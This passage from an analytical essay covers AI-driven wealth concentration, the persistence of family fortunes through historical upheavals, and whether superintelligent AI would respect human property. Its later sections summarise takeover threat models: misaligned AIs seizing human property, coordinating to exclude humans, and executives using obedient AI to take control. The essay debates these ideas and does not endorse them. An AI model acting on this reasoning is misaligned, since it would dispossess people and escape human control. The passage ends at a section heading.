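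Recent events partly contradict this. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, sold 1.127 billion shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, or about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It had considered reserving up to a fifth of the offering for individuals, according to *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI filed for its own public offering in June (ABC News, *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO*, 2026). Index funds and American workplace pension plans should gradually buy Anthropic's shares too, according to *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026).

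But the public invested late. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, and the valuation range in Parry's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) implies about 18 billion shares, so the company was then worth about $2 trillion. Its value had roughly doubled in six months, and savers who relied on index funds had missed nearly all of that growth and all of the earlier growth.

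Even an early stake in the right technology may disappoint, because most of the gains may go to owners of whatever complements it, as with the railways. Trammell and Patel cite the economist William Nordhaus for this, but his finding is worse for investors of any kind. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) concluded that producers captured only a minuscule fraction of the benefits of technological advances between 1948 and 2001, and that consumers got most of the rest. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* puts innovators' share at about 2.2 percent. A small fraction of an enormous gain can still make a founder a billionaire. But if competition among AI developers drove prices down in the same way, AI could transform the economy without making its shareholders a new elite.

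The commenter who told Laine that value would move to new bottlenecks also thought "capital" was too broad a word for this discussion. Laine replied that chip factories and power stations are capital, and the commenter answered that the word also covers ice cream trucks.

### Heirs, spending sprees and trusts

If three children split a fortune equally and reinvested everything at a return of 30 percent a year, each would have as much as the original fortune after a little over four years. But everyone else's wealth would have grown too, so each would still be only a third as rich as an only child whose parents had been as wealthy as theirs. With no wages to save, the children couldn't catch up by working, so Trammell and Patel expect the parents' wealth per child and the fraction of it they pass on to determine what each child has.

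Spending sprees would have equally lasting effects. Suppose a brother and sister inherit $10 million each and the sister spends half of hers in the first year. If both then earn the same return and save the same fraction of their income, she will always be half as rich as he is, and her descendants will be half as rich as his if the families have the same number of children. Trammell and Patel think that such sprees have helped limit how long family fortunes last, and that families would try harder to prevent them if they understood that the effects would now be permanent.

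A trust can keep wealth growing by leaving it to descendants without the right to spend it quickly. An AI trustee might be stricter than a human one, because people may find it easier to bind an AI to a policy. Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year, which uses up most of a 6 percent return but would hardly slow their growth if investments returned 30 percent.

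Mowshowitz objects that in a world this advanced, the very rich probably wouldn't die, so there might be few inheritances. That would make the ranking by wealth more rigid, since fewer fortunes would be divided among heirs or lost by reckless ones. To keep their places, the rich would still have to avoid being reckless themselves for a very long time.

### The Kelly rule

Patient savers can also lose their place by taking too much risk, or too little. The Kelly rule gives the amount to stake if one wants wealth to grow as fast as possible over many repeated bets. Medo, Pis'mak and Zhang (2008), in *Diversification and limited information in the Kelly game*, explain it with a bet that doubles the stake with probability $p$ and loses it otherwise. An investor who stakes a fraction $f$ of her wealth every time has an average growth rate of

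$$G(f) = p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

which is highest at

$$f^* = 2p - 1$$

If the chance of winning is 60 percent, she should stake 20 percent of her wealth. The table shows what happens to an investor who starts with $1 and wins exactly 60 percent of the time.

| Fraction staked | Growth per bet | After 100 bets | After 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $4.50 | $3.4 million |
| 20% | 2.0% | $7.49 | $556 million |
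| 40% | −0.2% | $0.78 | $0.09 |
| 100% | Ruin at the first loss | $0 | $0 |

Staking everything gives the highest average wealth because a tiny number of investors win every time and become extremely rich, but the chance of surviving ten such bets is 0.6 percent. The cautious investor in the first row never comes close to ruin, but after 1,000 bets she has less than a hundredth of what the Kelly investor has.

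Trammell and Patel use this to predict who would eventually own nearly all wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, and some people invest roughly by the Kelly rule, the probability that those people own at least any given share of wealth below 100 percent approaches 1 over time. Trammell and Patel don't claim that everyone should invest this way. Someone who cares about living comfortably, and not about owning galaxies, could sensibly take less risk.

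Medo and colleagues quote the economist Harry Markowitz's remark that a penny invested at 6.01 percent eventually overtakes a million dollars invested at 6 percent. That would take about 195,000 years. Over any period that people now alive are likely to care about, a large head start would matter much more than a slightly better strategy.

The rule also requires investors to know their odds. Medo and colleagues calculate that if the true chance of winning is 51 percent, an investor who has to estimate it from past results needs at least 1,761 of them before she can expect to make money. No investor will have that many earlier transitions to learn from. In the market simulations of *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (2020), Kelly investors usually survived for a long time but could still go bust when prices rose for years and then suddenly dropped. It is fairly plausible that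 an AI boom would follow that pattern.

The prediction is also weaker when new investors keep entering the market. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), their arrival keeps the market from eliminating investors with mistaken beliefs, and prices reflect the opinions of rich people who were right in the past. If full automation meant that newcomers brought no earnings of their own, this effect might shrink, and the Kelly investors' advantage would have more time to grow.

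People who start far behind will stay behind if they follow the same rule as the people ahead of them. Trammell and Patel say their only hope of catching up is to take unusually large risks, and that most who try will go bust. The few who succeed would still bring some new people near the top.

### Proving what one owns

All of this assumes that owners can find out what they own. Suppose the surgeon's phone picks up malicious software that generates everything she sees on it. Her brokerage app falsely shows that her AI shares have collapsed, and fake news reports and videos explain why. She might sell them at a very low price to whoever arranged the deception, or give up on them and stop checking.

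Less dramatic methods could work on more people. Controlling shareholders might sell a company cheaply to another firm they own, or have it hire its largest investors at huge salaries and stop paying dividends. Many countries have laws against treating small shareholders this way, but somebody has to notice the scheme and prove it. That gets harder if the company has much better AI than its shareholders, and if courts can no longer trust recordings and documents.

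Deceiving one surgeon doesn't alter the share register, though. Brokers, fund managers and custodian banks keep their own records, and a pension fund with a large holding in the same company has the motive and the lawyers to defend the register. A small investor who owns shares alongside such a fund gets some of that protection for free. The danger is much greater if the institutions themselves lose track of what is true. The people best placed to keep their wealth would then be those who physically control the machines.

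### Which owners have the advantage

Laine and Millidge disagree less than they seem to, because their arguments apply most strongly at different times. New kinds of capital could change who is rich during the transition. Once AI labour is for sale and the important new industries exist, the people who are rich by then could stay rich. Being rich today would matter mainly as a head start in the transition.

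During the reshuffling, founders, early employees and large private investors have the best chances, if they chose the right firms. A billionaire whose money is in hotels might do worse than an engineer with shares in a chip start-up. Someone with a broad index fund would probably stay ahead of a neighbour whose only asset is a house, but fall behind people who could invest before companies went public. Afterwards the advantage would pass to owners who spend little, have few heirs or bind them with trusts, and take enough risk to keep their wealth growing without going bust, and a foundation might fit that description better than any family.

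If AIs could own property and nobody could reliably align them, even these owners' share of the world's wealth would probably shrink, though they might still be far richer than anyone is today.

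## What earlier upheavals did to fortunes and family standing

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in inequality have nearly always followed wars that mobilised whole populations, revolutions, the collapse of states, or plagues. If he is right, a peaceful transition to advanced AI would probably leave inequality high, though a violent one might reduce it.

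But Scheidel mostly measures the gap between rich and poor, which can shrink while the same families stay on top. Some of the levelling forces he describes also worked only because people's labour was valuable. The Black Death raised wages because it left too few workers to farm the land, and that wouldn't happen if machines did the farming. Economists have had to follow names through censuses and tax records to learn what became of particular families.

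### Britain's landowners

Millidge's example of an elite displaced by new kinds of capital is the landed aristocracy, which did lose its dominance, but slowly. Landowners made up more than half of Britain's very richest people until about 1880, roughly a century after the first cotton mills, according to the historian W. D. Rubinstein's *Men of Property* (1981). Nobody had confiscated their estates, and industry made some of them more valuable, because landowners could mine the coal under their fields or lease the land to a growing town.

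The later decline of Britain's landed families began in the late 1870s, when railways and steamships brought in cheap American grain, and crop prices and farm rents fell. Taxes on inherited estates came afterwards, and many families sold land after the First World War.

Legal arrangements called strict settlements long prevented many heirs from selling the family's land, until Parliament loosened the rules in 1882. The settlements protected families from reckless heirs, much as an AI trustee might, but they also left families stuck with farmland when it was a poor investment.

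The British case supports Millidge's claim about relative decline, but it gives little reason to expect old owners to become poor or to lose their status quickly. Landowners had several generations to buy railway shares. If AI compressed the same change into ten years, today's owners would have far less time to change their investments, though most hold assets that are much easier to sell than land.

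### American slaveholders after emancipation

Emancipation abolished a category of property. By the accounting of the time, enslaved people made up about half of the wealth of the American South in 1860, and only about a fifth of white households there owned slaves. When Britain abolished slavery in its empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million to compensate slaveholders. Slaveholders in the American South received no compensation, except in Washington, D.C. Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of the median white Southern household fell by 38 percent, and richer households lost more.

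Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, followed these families through the census. They linked about 200,000 household heads from 1860 to 1870, 350,000 of their sons to 1900, and 130,000 grandsons to 1940. They mainly compared white households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of that wealth in slaves.

The registers of slaveholders are hard to match with the census, so the three economists also used surnames, checking whether people with a given surname in a given county had tended to own many slaves. Near the top of the wealth distribution, households with slaveholding surnames had about 15 percent less wealth in 1870 than households with other surnames that had started out equally rich. Many people with other surnames had owned slaves too, so this gap understates how much slaveholders lost. After adjusting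 for this, the economists estimate that slaveholders lost about 38 percent relative to people who had been equally rich but owned no slaves.

By 1900 the gap between the sons had disappeared. Sons from the richest tenth of households even seemed to be 5 to 15 percent ahead of their peers. The published version of the paper, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), makes a slightly weaker claim, that the sons had recovered "almost entirely" by 1900 and the grandsons had converged completely by 1940.

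The census stopped asking about wealth after 1870, so these results rely on estimates of the sons' wealth in 1900, based on their occupations and where they lived. A merchant is assigned a typical merchant's wealth, regardless of what he actually owned. This is an important weakness, because if slaveholders' sons found good occupations but remained poorer than others in the same line of work, the estimates would not show the gap.

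The comparison is also with other rich Southerners. In 1870, even Southerners who probably hadn't owned slaves held at least 50 percent less wealth than Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. Their sons inherited about a quarter of that loss and their grandsons about a tenth. Slaveholding families regained their place within a region that had fallen behind, and the richest family in a country that missed out on AI would be in roughly the same position.

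Other historians have found more disruption. Dupont and Rosenbloom, cited by Ager and colleagues, found much more turnover among the richest households in the South than in the North during the 1860s. An older study of 254 Southern industrialists concluded that about 80 percent of new wealth came from people whose parents had owned no slaves. The higher turnover fits easily with a later recovery, since fathers could fall out of the elite and their sons could climb back. The study of industrialists is harder to reconcile with one, although in North Carolina more than 60 percent of textile mill owners came from prominent planter or farming families.

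### How the slaveholders' sons recovered

Ager and colleagues doubt that slaveholders' sons recovered because their fathers were unusually good at business and passed this on. In towns, the comparison was with equally rich merchants and manufacturers, and the slaveholders' sons still caught up. Skill at managing plantations is also an unlikely explanation, since sons recovered in counties that grew little cotton.

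Social connections fit the evidence better. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families, especially families that had lost less than their own. Relatives and friends could provide credit or a job. Edward Copelan, whose family had lost its slaves and much of its wealth, left farming, became a clerk and ended up a successful merchant in Georgia.

The planters also kept most of their land, and proposals to divide it among freed people had failed by 1866. Although planters no longer legally owned their workers, they kept enough political power to hold down wages. They then lobbied for laws that punished vagrancy and stopped other employers from luring workers away. Groups such as the Ku Klux Klan terrorised black workers.

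Some families lost land or other property too. In a column about the same research, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019) look at areas where General Sherman's army destroyed property, and at a coastal strip where the Union temporarily confiscated land. Wealthy households there lost up to 40 percent relative to similar households in neighbouring counties, yet their sons caught up completely. This is fairly good evidence that the recovery didn't depend only on surviving property, though a temporary confiscation is much milder than a permanent one.

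An earlier episode in Georgia, in which families gained wealth instead of losing it, supports the same conclusion. In 1832 the state gave away land by lottery, and the economists Bleakley and Ferrie found that the winners did not pass their extra wealth on to their children. By contrast, families that lost money but kept their friends regained most of their position.

### China's old elite

The Chinese Communists went much further than the Union. They confiscated landlords' land, and during the Cultural Revolution they attacked the advantages that educated parents could give their children. In *Persistence through Revolutions*, Alberto Alesina and colleagues (2020) used archives, censuses and household surveys to measure how thoroughly these policies worked.

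China's Communist and Cultural Revolutions made people more equal for a while. But people whose grandparents belonged to the pre-revolution elite now earn about 16 percent more than others and have spent about 11 percent longer in education. Alesina and colleagues found signs that these families had passed on knowledge, skills and values, and that their networks of relatives had survived.

The landlords' grandchildren had a 16 percent advantage in income, which is striking after two revolutions that aimed to remove it. They didn't get the land back, but they got better jobs than their neighbours in an economy that had started to reward education again. These figures probably understate how badly the old elite fared, because a survey can't include families who fled abroad or left no descendants.

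### Surnames in Florence and England

Florence was short of money after its wars with Milan, so in 1427 it surveyed the wealth and occupations of about 10,000 families. *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) matched the surnames in that survey with the city's tax records for 2011. About 800 surnames appeared in both, and about 52,000 taxpayers in 2011 had one of them.

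The estimated elasticity between people's earnings in 1427 and the earnings of people with the same surname today is 0.04. This elasticity measures how much of a proportional advantage is passed on, not how easily machines replace workers. People whose namesakes were at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 now earn about 5 percent more than those whose namesakes were at the 10th, or around €1,200 a year given average earnings of about €24,000. For property wealth, the difference is 12 percent, or about €19,000.

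Sharing a surname doesn't prove descent. To check that the surnames were informative, Barone and Mocetti randomly reassigned them among modern taxpayers a million times, and fewer than one in a hundred of these shuffles produced a link as strong as the real one. Families that left Florence or died out are a bigger problem. If none of their descendants had inherited any advantage, the elasticity for earnings would drop to 0.016.

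Even 0.04 is surprisingly high. If each generation passes on a fixed fraction of its advantage to the next, very little should remain after 20 generations:

| Fraction passed on each time | Left after 3 generations | Left after 5 | Left after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 10% | 2% | 0.00002% |
| 0.75 | 42% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 0.85 | 61% | 44% | 4% |

The first row uses Barone and Mocetti's estimate for parents and children in Florence in recent decades. Families would have had to pass on about 85 percent of their advantage in each generation to produce the 0.04 link between 1427 and today through parents alone. Barone and Mocetti suggest that mobility was much lower before industrialisation, and that grandparents may influence their grandchildren directly. They also find that people are slightly more likely to be lawyers, bankers or goldsmiths if people with their surname were in 1427.

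The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks it is close to a general rule that family status is highly persistent. In *The Son Also Rises* (2014), he used surnames to trace status back to 1300 in England and 1700 in Sweden. He concluded that families pass on roughly three quarters of their status each generation, and that this rate varies little between periods and countries. If he is right, an upheaval that changes the economy might do little to change which families do well in it.

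Clark's critics think his method exaggerates how strongly status persists across generations. An individual's income depends partly on luck, and averaging over everybody with a rare surname removes most of the luck. But averaging also gives more weight to anything the whole group shares, such as ethnicity. The economist Raj Chetty and his colleagues argue that Clark is therefore measuring how quickly groups converge, not how quickly individuals do. Other researchers tested some of his predictions on family data and didn't find support for them. The Florentine study also uses surname averages, but this criticism applies less to it because it doesn't pick out surnames that belonged to an elite or an underclass.

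Freschi (2024) followed the descendants of Florentine foundlings, children whose parents had abandoned them. Many of these families moved up from the bottom of society, which suggests that the old elite's persistence wasn't typical. In 2005, the descendants still had lower incomes than a comparison group.

Florence's six centuries are weaker evidence about a sudden break than they might seem. Barone and Mocetti point out that no revolution overturned the city's whole social order in that time. Its families had about twenty generations to adapt to changes that might take one generation or less if AI progress is fast.

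### Russia's vouchers

In the early 1990s the Russian government owned nearly everything and wanted to give much of it away. According to Supyan, supporters of free distribution argued that the whole population had helped to create the state's enterprises and so deserved a share. Citizens received vouchers that they could exchange for shares in about 14,000 enterprises.

Russia's voucher privatization distributed new claims about as equally as any programme could, but control went to insiders. Black, who says he was an early supporter of the programme, judges the voucher auctions "moderately honest" in *Russian privatization and corporate governance*. But he says that they put managers in control, and that managers and controlling shareholders then made deals with their own companies at other owners' expense. The old elite had thus turned part of its status, its managerial posts, into property.

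Russian investment funds, which might have protected small owners by pooling their votes, had relatively little influence because insiders dominated the firms, according to Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski's *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, a survey of 148 funds that held shares in about 5,000 firms. The funds' holdings were also small. Galbi Think's *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation* reports that about 500 active funds collected 23.2 percent of all vouchers but ended up with only roughly 6 percent of the privatised firms.

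After the voucher stage of privatization, the Russian government transferred large oil, gas and metal companies to private owners between 1995 and 1998 through "loans for shares", in which banks lent it money and took stakes in the companies as security. Guriev and Rachinsky (2006) write in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* that by the middle of the next decade, a relatively small number of tycoons controlled a substantial share of the economy. Braguinsky writes in *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia* that the owners of the most valuable assets were politically connected.

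The result was only partly due to people selling their vouchers too cheaply. Even someone who kept her shares had little protection if the factory's manager sold its output to his own trading company at a low price. The same could happen if a government gave every citizen an equal stake in AI companies. The stakes would stay valuable only if somebody could stop whoever ran the companies from taking the profits first.

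### Recovery when nobody needs human work

The slaveholders' sons recovered by becoming merchants, mill owners and white-collar workers. The grandchildren of China's landlords recovered through schooling and better-paid jobs. After losing their property, these families kept mainly an ability to earn. Under full automation that ability would be worth little or nothing, so a family that lost its capital couldn't recover through work.

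Some of what helped these families might still work. A habit of thrift would help anyone who still had capital. A ruined family whose friends still owned data centres could borrow from them or marry into their families, even if no one in either family had a job. But if a whole class lost everything at once, its members would have nothing to lend one another.

History may therefore make lost fortunes look easier to rebuild than they would be after full automation. It may also make surviving fortunes look easier to overtake, because the people who overtook old families usually began by working. An owner who kept her property through the transition could be safer than any Florentine banker, but if she lost it partway through, she might never get it back.

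During part of the transition itself, though, human skills would still be worth something. An engineer who lost his savings in a crash could still get a job with shares at the next AI company through former colleagues. The Southern evidence applies fairly well to him but much less to his children.

### Conquest

The families discussed so far lived among people who still had some use for them, but conquerors often have less use for the elite they defeat. Domesday Book, the survey that William the Conqueror ordered in 1085, shows that after the Norman invasion of 1066 the English elite kept only about 5 percent of the land south of the river Tees. Their valid titles under English law did not protect them, because William now controlled the law.

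Simon Lermen compares humans facing superintelligence to the Aztecs facing the Spanish. Conquest is the closest historical comparison if AI systems come to hold most of the power and pursue their own aims, though it is too optimistic in one respect. The Normans needed English peasants to work the land they had taken, and many conquerors have relied on local nobles to collect taxes and keep order, which gave the conquered something to bargain with. Humans would not have this leverage over machines that could do all the work themselves.

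The comparison is much weaker if AI does what its owners want. Courts would then still protect shareholders' property, and the history of Britain's landowners would be a better guide to their future than that of the English nobles of 1066. But a government with far better AI than its rivals could still conquer them and seize their citizens' property, even if its machines followed every order.

A conqueror can also dispossess landowners without openly confiscating their land. When the United States took California from Mexico, it promised in the 1848 peace treaty to respect Mexican landowners' property. Three years later, Congress required them to prove their titles before an American commission. The cases often took well over a decade, and many owners who won had already sold or mortgaged their land to pay the lawyers.

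## Whether superintelligent AI would respect human property

Superintelligent AI could set the terms on which every human owner holds property, as the United States did for Mexican landowners after it took California, unless the AI had some reason to leave human property alone.

### Records, courts and force

If a stranger moved into the surgeon's house, she could point to an entry in the land registry, a judge could order the stranger to leave, and police could carry him out. Her shares depend on a similar arrangement, with a share register instead of a land registry.

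The police are strong enough to take a homeowner's house for themselves. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* explains why they usually don't. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Law prevents this because nearly everyone commits in advance to side with the victim, so even a powerful thief faces a much more powerful group. To succeed, he would have to persuade people who together hold most of the power to change sides at the same moment, without anyone reporting him.

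At present every member of that majority is human. If AI systems came to hold most of the power, whether the surgeon kept the house would depend on what the AIs wanted and what they expected of one another.

### Lermen's argument

Simon Lermen's essay *On Owning Galaxies* (January 2026) disputes the idea that people will soon be able to trade OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies. Lermen argues that property rights are entries in government databases, and that powerful people already routinely ignore them. He doubts that a chief executive with an AI loyal only to him would step down just because the board had a legal right to remove him. He also cites the Spanish, who took the Aztecs' gold because they had the power to do so.

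There is a good argument that property can't outlast the power that enforces it, but powerful people don't always take everything. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI labs, says that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. But those nobles were useful to the Spanish, and humans might not be useful to a superintelligence.

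Lermen then asks the reader to imagine being the AI. It could keep the universe and use it as it likes, or hand it over to much less intelligent creatures who might later replace it. He expects it to keep the universe, and thinks most goals it might have would leave no room for humans. One commenter objected that this depends on how the AI is misaligned, since not every misaligned AI would want to spread as far as possible. That's true, but more resources would help with most large goals, so an AI with no rivals would probably take them.

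If there were several misaligned AIs, they might respect one another's property to avoid a destructive war. Lermen accepts this but sees no reason for them to extend that respect to humans. Lermen argues that superintelligences would have their own system for establishing ownership, just as dogs mark trees and humans sign contracts.

AIs could also take people's property legally. Lermen expects that an advanced AI could get people to sign everything away in a binding contract. An AI far more intelligent than human owners could also take their property gradually over decades through advertising, small print and lobbying, which are all legal. The obvious defence is an equally capable AI that works for the owner, so this danger is greatest if people can't get advisers they can trust.

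Lermen's last argument is that even an AI that really cared about people would have no particular reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it gained power. People who sped up AI development hoping to own galaxies might get nothing.

### The assumptions behind Trammell and Patel's forecast

Lermen names Patel as one of his targets, and other critics made similar objections to the essay Patel wrote with Trammell. Mowshowitz lists what he thinks their forecast of ever-growing inequality takes for granted:

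- The universe continues to support human life.
- Humans remain the main owners of capital.
- They keep control of their decisions and invest sensibly, even though AI minds far outmatch theirs.
- Property claims hold indefinitely, however large they become.

Their proposals for taxing the rich also require a working human government that can collect the money. Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from these assumptions by basic mathematics, but objects that they assume away the most important problems.

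Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could kill everyone, compared relying on human legal titles to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that property has not historically been robust to changes this large. The technology analyst Ben Thompson found it odd that AI could become so capable and still obey property law as people understood it in 2025.

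Trammell and Patel said they were exploring what follows if AI makes capital a true substitute for labour, so none of this refutes their model. But it matters a lot to anyone who reads the model as a forecast. Patel states the missing condition himself in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, writing that humanity's entire stake depends on the survival of today's system of laws, contracts and property rights. He thinks that system will survive only if AIs find it in their interest to work within it.

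### Misaligned AIs that need property law

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people should worry less about what AIs value and more about whether they obey a shared law. He compared humans in a world of vastly more capable robots to retirees choosing a country, who would want low prices and little crime and probably wouldn't consult a survey of the residents' values. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on their investments if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans.

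A follow-up, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, considers why working people don't kill retirees and take their savings. Organising it would take a lot of effort, so the loot would have to be large. Doing it once would make it easier to do again, and everyone would worry about being next. Retirees could also suggest other victims, and their friends and relatives would warn them.

People also spare retirees out of compassion, which AIs might lack. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* tries to separate the reasons for sparing them that depend on human nature from those that don't, and concludes that fear of punishment and of setting a precedent could both restrain AIs.

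A simple calculation shows how strong that fear would have to be. Suppose humans own a fraction $h$ of all wealth, and AIs plan to seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. The seizure destroys a fraction $c$ of all wealth, and the precedent gives each AI a probability $p$ of later losing everything. On average, an AI gains only if

$$(1-p)(1-c) > 1-h$$

If humans own 10 percent of all property and seizing it destroys nothing, an AI should refuse to seize it if the precedent this sets gives the AI more than a 10 percent chance of ruin. If humans own 90 percent, the AI should accept any risk below 90 percent. AIs would therefore have the most to gain from seizing human property early in the transition, when humans own nearly everything, but they would also be less able to take it then.

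In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that a seizure would do great damage. The property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take it. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their own property was safe afterwards. When the Bolsheviks confiscated factories and grain between 1918 and 1921, industrial output fell by about 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent.

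The Bolsheviks were also fighting a civil war, so confiscation was not solely to blame. A more serious difficulty is that they took property from the people who did the work. If humans did no useful work, AIs could seize their property without giving any human worker a reason to stop working.

Assadi answers that AIs will become obsolete too. An AI that is the best engineer in the world one year might have savings but no one willing to hire it a few years later. If AIs had established that useless owners lose their property, it would lose its savings too. Even an AI that expected to remain the most capable might worry that weaker AIs would refuse to work for it.

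Filan pointed out that strong AIs could gain more from robbing weak ones than humans gain from robbing each other, because they could run copies of themselves on the stolen computers. Assadi replied that the weak AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first. They agreed it was an open question whether strong AIs could protect the hardware.

Filan also asked why humans don't spare pigs out of fear that AIs will one day treat humans the same way. Assadi said that most people have never thought about it, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. But Filan's impression is that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarians either, though they have thought about this risk. This is weak evidence against Assadi's theory.

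One irrational seizure could also start a chain reaction. Assadi thinks the United States acted against its own interests when it broke its treaties with the Cherokees, because other tribes then had less reason to trust it. If 100 groups of AIs each had an independent half-percent chance of trying to seize human property, the chance that at least one would try is 39 percent. Assadi hopes that other AIs would stop any group that tried, to protect the system.

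### Whether AIs could leave humans out

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs could rob humans and still trust one another, just as a farmer who takes eggs from his hens doesn't get a reputation as a thief. The AIs might inspect each other's minds for dishonesty, or jointly build a new AI to represent them all. Humans couldn't join such an agreement, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one.

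The supplement also describes an imaginary city where the law gives most property to mice and lets them make the big decisions by running across a board of options. Nobody could predict how the humans would take over, but the mice very likely wouldn't stay in charge.

Assadi doubts that AIs could read each other's minds so easily. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. He also thinks that humans fail to trade with ants mainly because ants, unlike people, can't understand an offer. An ice cream seller on a beach is safe from Amazon even though he may understand very little about how it works.

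However, the ice cream seller has a human government to protect him from Amazon, and Amazon's managers could easily imagine the same government failing to protect them. AIs would need to feel similarly at risk when they saw humans lose their property. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* warns that they might not if the line between humans and AIs were clear, since everyone could treat robbing humans as a special case. The essay suggests that many kinds of AIs, and mixtures of humans and robots, would blur the line.

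None of this helps if a single AI becomes stronger than everyone else combined. The supplement treats that as a real possibility and adds that several AIs might merge. Assadi agrees that property rights couldn't restrain such an AI. He gives a 5 to 10 percent chance to the main route he considers, a rapid feedback loop in which AI improves its own software. Whether that happens depends partly on how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If the number is above 1, progress can speed up by itself. Assadi thinks the number for recent AI research is about equally likely to be above or below 1, but he expects a shortage of computers and fresh data to slow the loop. He says the underlying estimates are extremely noisy, so the 5 to 10 percent figure is not very reliable.

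### Property rights for AIs

Current law lets people own AIs but doesn't let AIs own anything. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, argues that this traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by disabling the other first, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue for damages, the two sides could make many small trades, and an attack would forfeit the gains from all future trades.

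Unlike theirs, Assadi's argument doesn't assume that AIs would still want to buy human labour. He would give AIs the right to earn wages, refuse work and own things like land and shares once their goals are fairly stable. He argues that humans could be pure investors, and that AIs would protect human property to protect their own.

Filan asked why anyone would pay to build an AI that could keep its wages. Assadi suggested that developers could train it to hand over its wages, or that the law could entitle them to a share of its income. Filan replied that if developers could reliably make an AI hand over its wages, they could presumably also make it respect human property. Assadi's best answer was that the first AIs may be easy to align but later generations could drift from their makers' values, and by then people would want a legal system that still protected them.

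The surgeon might not welcome this reform. She could still own part of a data centre or an AI company, but the company would no longer own its AIs, so her shares might lose much of their value. Assadi compares the reform to the abolition of slavery, after which people kept their other property.

He also accepts that AIs would end up with most of the world's wealth, because they would earn more than humans and invest their earnings. Millidge expected the same in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). If humans started with 99 percent of wealth and earned 20 percent a year, while AIs earned 30 percent and everyone reinvested everything, AIs would own half of all wealth after about 57 years, and humans would own about 3 percent after a century. But by year 57, human wealth would have grown about 33,000-fold. Humans could stop being the wealthiest group without becoming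 poor, provided that AIs didn't make land and energy too expensive for them.

Mowshowitz expects that if humans lost their wealth too slowly, AIs might band together and take the rest while still respecting one another's property. He says this has often happened to groups that had lost their power but still owned a lot. The earlier calculation gives this worry some support. A seizure is worth more when the victims own more, so humans might be safer owning 3 percent of a vast economy than 90 percent of it.

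Patel is more hopeful. He compares humans to American retirees, who receive roughly a fifth of the income of people earning six figures. Those workers pay because becoming outlaws or leaving the country would be worse, and Patel thinks AIs might accept a moderate tax for the same reason. But retirees can vote, and a commenter replied that it's hard to find any group that kept its political power after losing its economic power.

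On a podcast, Assadi guessed that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement is 5 to 10 percent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. For a shareholder, it probably matters more whether there is one dominant AI or many. A dominant misaligned AI would leave her with nothing, and she probably wouldn't survive. With many AIs, she has some chance of keeping her property, especially if the AIs already rely on the same courts and banks as she does.

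### AI loyal to its developer's leaders

An AI could also be perfectly obedient to a handful of people. Shareholders elect a company's directors, but one participant in the debate over Lermen's essay pointed out that most shareholders would have no direct influence on an AI's values during the critical period. The company's executives and engineers would have that influence, and they could then decide whether everyone else kept their property.

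Scott Alexander replied to Lermen that a chief executive would find this very hard to arrange. At OpenAI, Alexander argued, chief executive Sam Altman would have to replace the alignment team with people who were both loyal and extremely competent, and retrain every important model over several months without anyone alerting the government. OpenAI would also need such a large lead that no rival company or country could stop it. Alexander noted that members of OpenAI's previous alignment teams had criticised Altman, quit and founded competitors. He asked how easily a hospital's chief executive could get the staff to poison the 1 percent of patients he disliked.

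Other commenters thought Alexander's picture of the plot was too crude. A leader could divide it into steps that each looked harmless, perhaps by keeping control of the system that publishes the AI's official instructions and changing them at the last moment. Or the whole company might cooperate at everyone else's expense, and then nobody inside would have a reason to object. Alexander's hospital example is a good answer to a secret personal takeover but not to a company-wide one, because employees who would refuse to make one man a dictator might still accept a policy that made all of them rich.

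Alexander thinks Altman would need support from other business and government leaders, who might be among OpenAI's largest shareholders and would want to keep money and property. He cited an ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped to write, in which a small committee controls the AIs. People with the right AI investments become enormously rich, but even the richest rank below the committee. The surgeon could do very well in that world as long as the committee saw no reason to take her shares, though a friend on the committee would protect her better than legal ownership.

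### AI loyal to the law

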